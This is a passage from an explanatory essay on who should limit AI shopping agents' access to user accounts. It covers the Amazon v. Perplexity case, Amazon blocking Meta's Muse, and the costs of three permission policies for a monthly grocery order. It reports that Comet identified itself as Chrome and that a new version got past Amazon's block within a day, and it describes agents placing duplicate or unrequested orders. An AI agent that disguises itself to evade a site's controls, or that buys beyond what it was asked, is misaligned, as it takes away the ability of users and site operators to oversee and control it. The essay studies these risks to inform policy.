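A household mostly risks its own money and has nobody whose job is to manage permissions. It gets the most protection for its effort by turning off one-click ordering and giving the agent a card with a low limit. An adult who understands the risk can reasonably choose to skip both.

An employee who delegates work to an agent risks the employer's money and other people's records, so the employee's own preference counts for less. Limits are also easier for an employer to set, because an administrator can define a narrow role once and assign it to hundreds of agents. The main danger is that staff will find the limits too slow and give an agent their own passwords or session cookies. An employer that takes a week to approve a suitable role may end up with less control than one that offers a slightly broader role immediately.

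Software teams have the strongest case for limits. An agent can do most of its work on a test copy, a separate credential takes little time to create, and deleting a live database can disrupt other businesses. An agent may need access to the live system during an outage, but the team can grant it for that repair and only on the machine being repaired. If the GitLab engineer's access had covered only the secondary server, the command they typed on the primary would have failed.

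### Amazon's suit against Perplexity

These arguments assume that the operator gets to choose, but the company that runs the site may also want to control access. Amazon and Perplexity have disputed this since at least 2024. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from Amazon's lawyer, gives Amazon's version of events. In November 2024, Perplexity was placing customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself, and it agreed to stop. The following August, Amazon found that the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser was working inside customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. Amazon blocked it, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that got around the block.

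Amazon sued in November 2025. In a public statement reported by Digital Commerce 360 (2025), it argued that an application that buys from other businesses should operate openly and respect their decisions about whether to take part, as food-delivery apps do with restaurants. Kaba added in the letter that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method, and that it put customers' data at risk. Comet also overlooked account state in a small way, by not offering customers the option to add a product to a delivery already on its way.

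Perplexity replied that a user's agent "works for you, not for Perplexity, and certainly not for Amazon". It said that Comet stored Amazon logins only on the user's device, and that Amazon was really interested in showing people advertisements and sponsored results. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which supports free speech and press freedom, told the appeals court in a brief that journalists and researchers also use tools that people voluntarily let into their accounts. It argued that computer-crime law shouldn't prohibit such tools.

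Both companies have money at stake, and each has a reasonable point. A shop can't apply special checks to an agent if it doesn't know the agent is present. But once it knows, it can shut out a competitor's agent for commercial reasons and call it customer protection. Kaba's letter doesn't mention purchases that customers never asked for, although SiliconANGLE reported that some early users of Comet didn't get what they wanted.

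#### What the courts decided

In March 2026 a district judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order while the case continued. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, the order barred Perplexity from using agents in the protected parts of Amazon's site and from using or creating Amazon accounts for that purpose. It never took effect because the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, paused it during the appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports.

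On August 4 the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Ropes & Gray, explains the reasoning. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, punishes anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Comet's agent takes screenshots on the user's machine and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions. Only the user's browser contacts Amazon, so the court concluded that the user was accessing Amazon's computers and that the agent was a tool. The court also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make people criminals for using an AI-assisted browser.

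Perplexity compared its agent to Apple's Safari browser filling in an address and payment details at checkout. Amazon answered that the agent does much more than display a page, and that Perplexity itself had likened it to an efficient human shopper. According to Rijo (2026) in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the court didn't choose between these comparisons.

The ruling is narrow. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the court as saying, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." The court left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. A company can win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails. Ropes & Gray note that hiQ, a company that collected data from LinkedIn, won an appeal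 under the same hacking law. A lower court then found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended in a judgment that included $500,000 in damages.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10, which left the August ruling in place.

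The case continues in the district court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on September 21 Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. The August ruling depended on which computers contacted Amazon's, so new evidence on that point could change the result.

#### A side effect of the ruling

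Ropes & Gray advise AI companies that they face less risk under the hacking law if the user's own device contacts the site. A cloud browser contacts the site from the AI company's computer, so the ruling may not protect the company. But a cloud browser starts without cookies, while an agent in the user's own browser may inherit every open session. A company that followed the legal advice could therefore give its agent access to more accounts.

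### Who should decide

Four parties could set the limits, and each lacks something the others have. Users know what they want but often don't know their own settings. The agent's maker can see how often its agent makes mistakes across many accounts, but it also wants the agent to complete as many tasks as possible. Employers are responsible for other people's records and can enforce a rule on their staff, but they may not know what a particular task requires. The site has a record of which cards are saved and whether one-click ordering is on, and its server can block an action regardless of the agent's reasoning.

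Amazon's recent conduct shows why customers might not want a site to decide whether to limit an agent's access to their accounts, since the site's interests can differ from theirs. On September 20 Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined a request to remove Amazon from the product. Amazon says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials, while Meta says that Muse can't see passwords or payment methods. Constantin reports that Amazon also complained about agents bypassing the personalisation on its shopping pages. According to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026), Amazon plans to block Google's and OpenAI's shopping agents as well. Yet Amazon offers its own tool that buys a product when the price falls, so it evidently doesn't object to all automated buying.

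A block like this also gives makers a reason not to identify their agents to shops. If makers hide their agents, shops can't run server-side checks like Hossen's, which depend on knowing that an agent is in control.

Sharing the decision would work better than giving it to one party. Sites should show agents the relevant settings and offer narrow permissions, such as one for reading prices. Makers should give agents little access at first. Users should be able to widen that access for their own accounts, and employers for work accounts. This would require sites to admit agents that identify themselves. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon's fight with Meta*, asks whether the big platforms will agree on rules for agents at all.

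For now, users may carry more of the legal risk than they realise. Amazon told people using Muse that an unauthorised agent's access violates terms "to which our customers have agreed". In comments published with McCarthy's article, Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against Perplexity's users. He worries that people could become liable by accident if they had to check every site's terms before visiting, but he also sees why the law might support a shop that has plainly refused access.

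### Three policies for a monthly grocery order

Suppose a household wants an agent to repeat a grocery order of about $320 every month, and the shop allows agents. It could choose one of these policies:

- **Full access with confirmation:** the agent works in the household's usual browser, with all its sessions and stored cards, and asks before it orders.
- **A restricted account:** the agent has its own account at the shop and a card that works only there, with a limit of $350 a month. Nobody approves the orders.
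- **Restricted by default, with temporary extension:** the agent starts signed out. Each month somebody signs it in to the usual shop account, which holds no card, and approves a single-use card for the exact total. They sign it out afterwards.

All but one of the following figures are invented. In 2% of months the agent places the order twice, which wastes $320, and in 10% it gets the basket wrong, which wastes $40. If nobody caught these mistakes, they would cost 0.02 × $320 + 0.10 × $40 = $10.40 a month on average. An attentive user misses 10% of the mistakes in the requests they see, and a tired user misses a third.

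With full access, the agent asks 92% of the time, the average in OpenAI's 2025 test of Operator. There is also a 0.5% chance each month that it triggers a $200 charge at another shop without realising that it is buying anything, which adds $1. Approving an order takes 50 cents' worth of the user's time, and signing the agent in takes another 50 cents' worth. For an attentive user, full access then costs:

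$10.40 × (1 − 0.92 × 0.9) + $1 + $0.50 = $3.29

| Policy | Monthly cost, attentive user | Monthly cost, tired user |
|---|---|---|
| Full access with confirmation | $3.29 | $5.52 |
| Restricted account | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Restricted by default, with temporary extension | $2.04 | $4.47 |

Temporary extension is the least expensive option for an attentive user, but the restricted account costs a tired user least. The restricted account costs both users the same because its protection doesn't depend on their attention. Its card declines a second order, so the only mistakes that get through are baskets with the wrong items.

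Full access would look better with a more reliable agent. If the agent always asked and never bought anything elsewhere, full access would cost the attentive user $1.54, less than either alternative. An operator with good evidence that its agent behaves this way could reasonably choose full access, although the agent could still reach everything else in the browser.

The table leaves out any member discount the household loses by using the restricted account. If its usual account earns a 2% discount, moving the order to the restricted account would give up $6.40 a month, more than the entire $4.00 in the table. Returns can also be harder from a separate account. Amazon raised this problem about the accounts that Perplexity managed for its customers, but a household that holds the password can sign in and arrange the return.

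If the list is fixed and there is no member discount, the household should choose the restricted account and use a program to check the basket against the list. If the list changes every month or the discount matters, temporary extension is better, as long as somebody reads the total before approving it.
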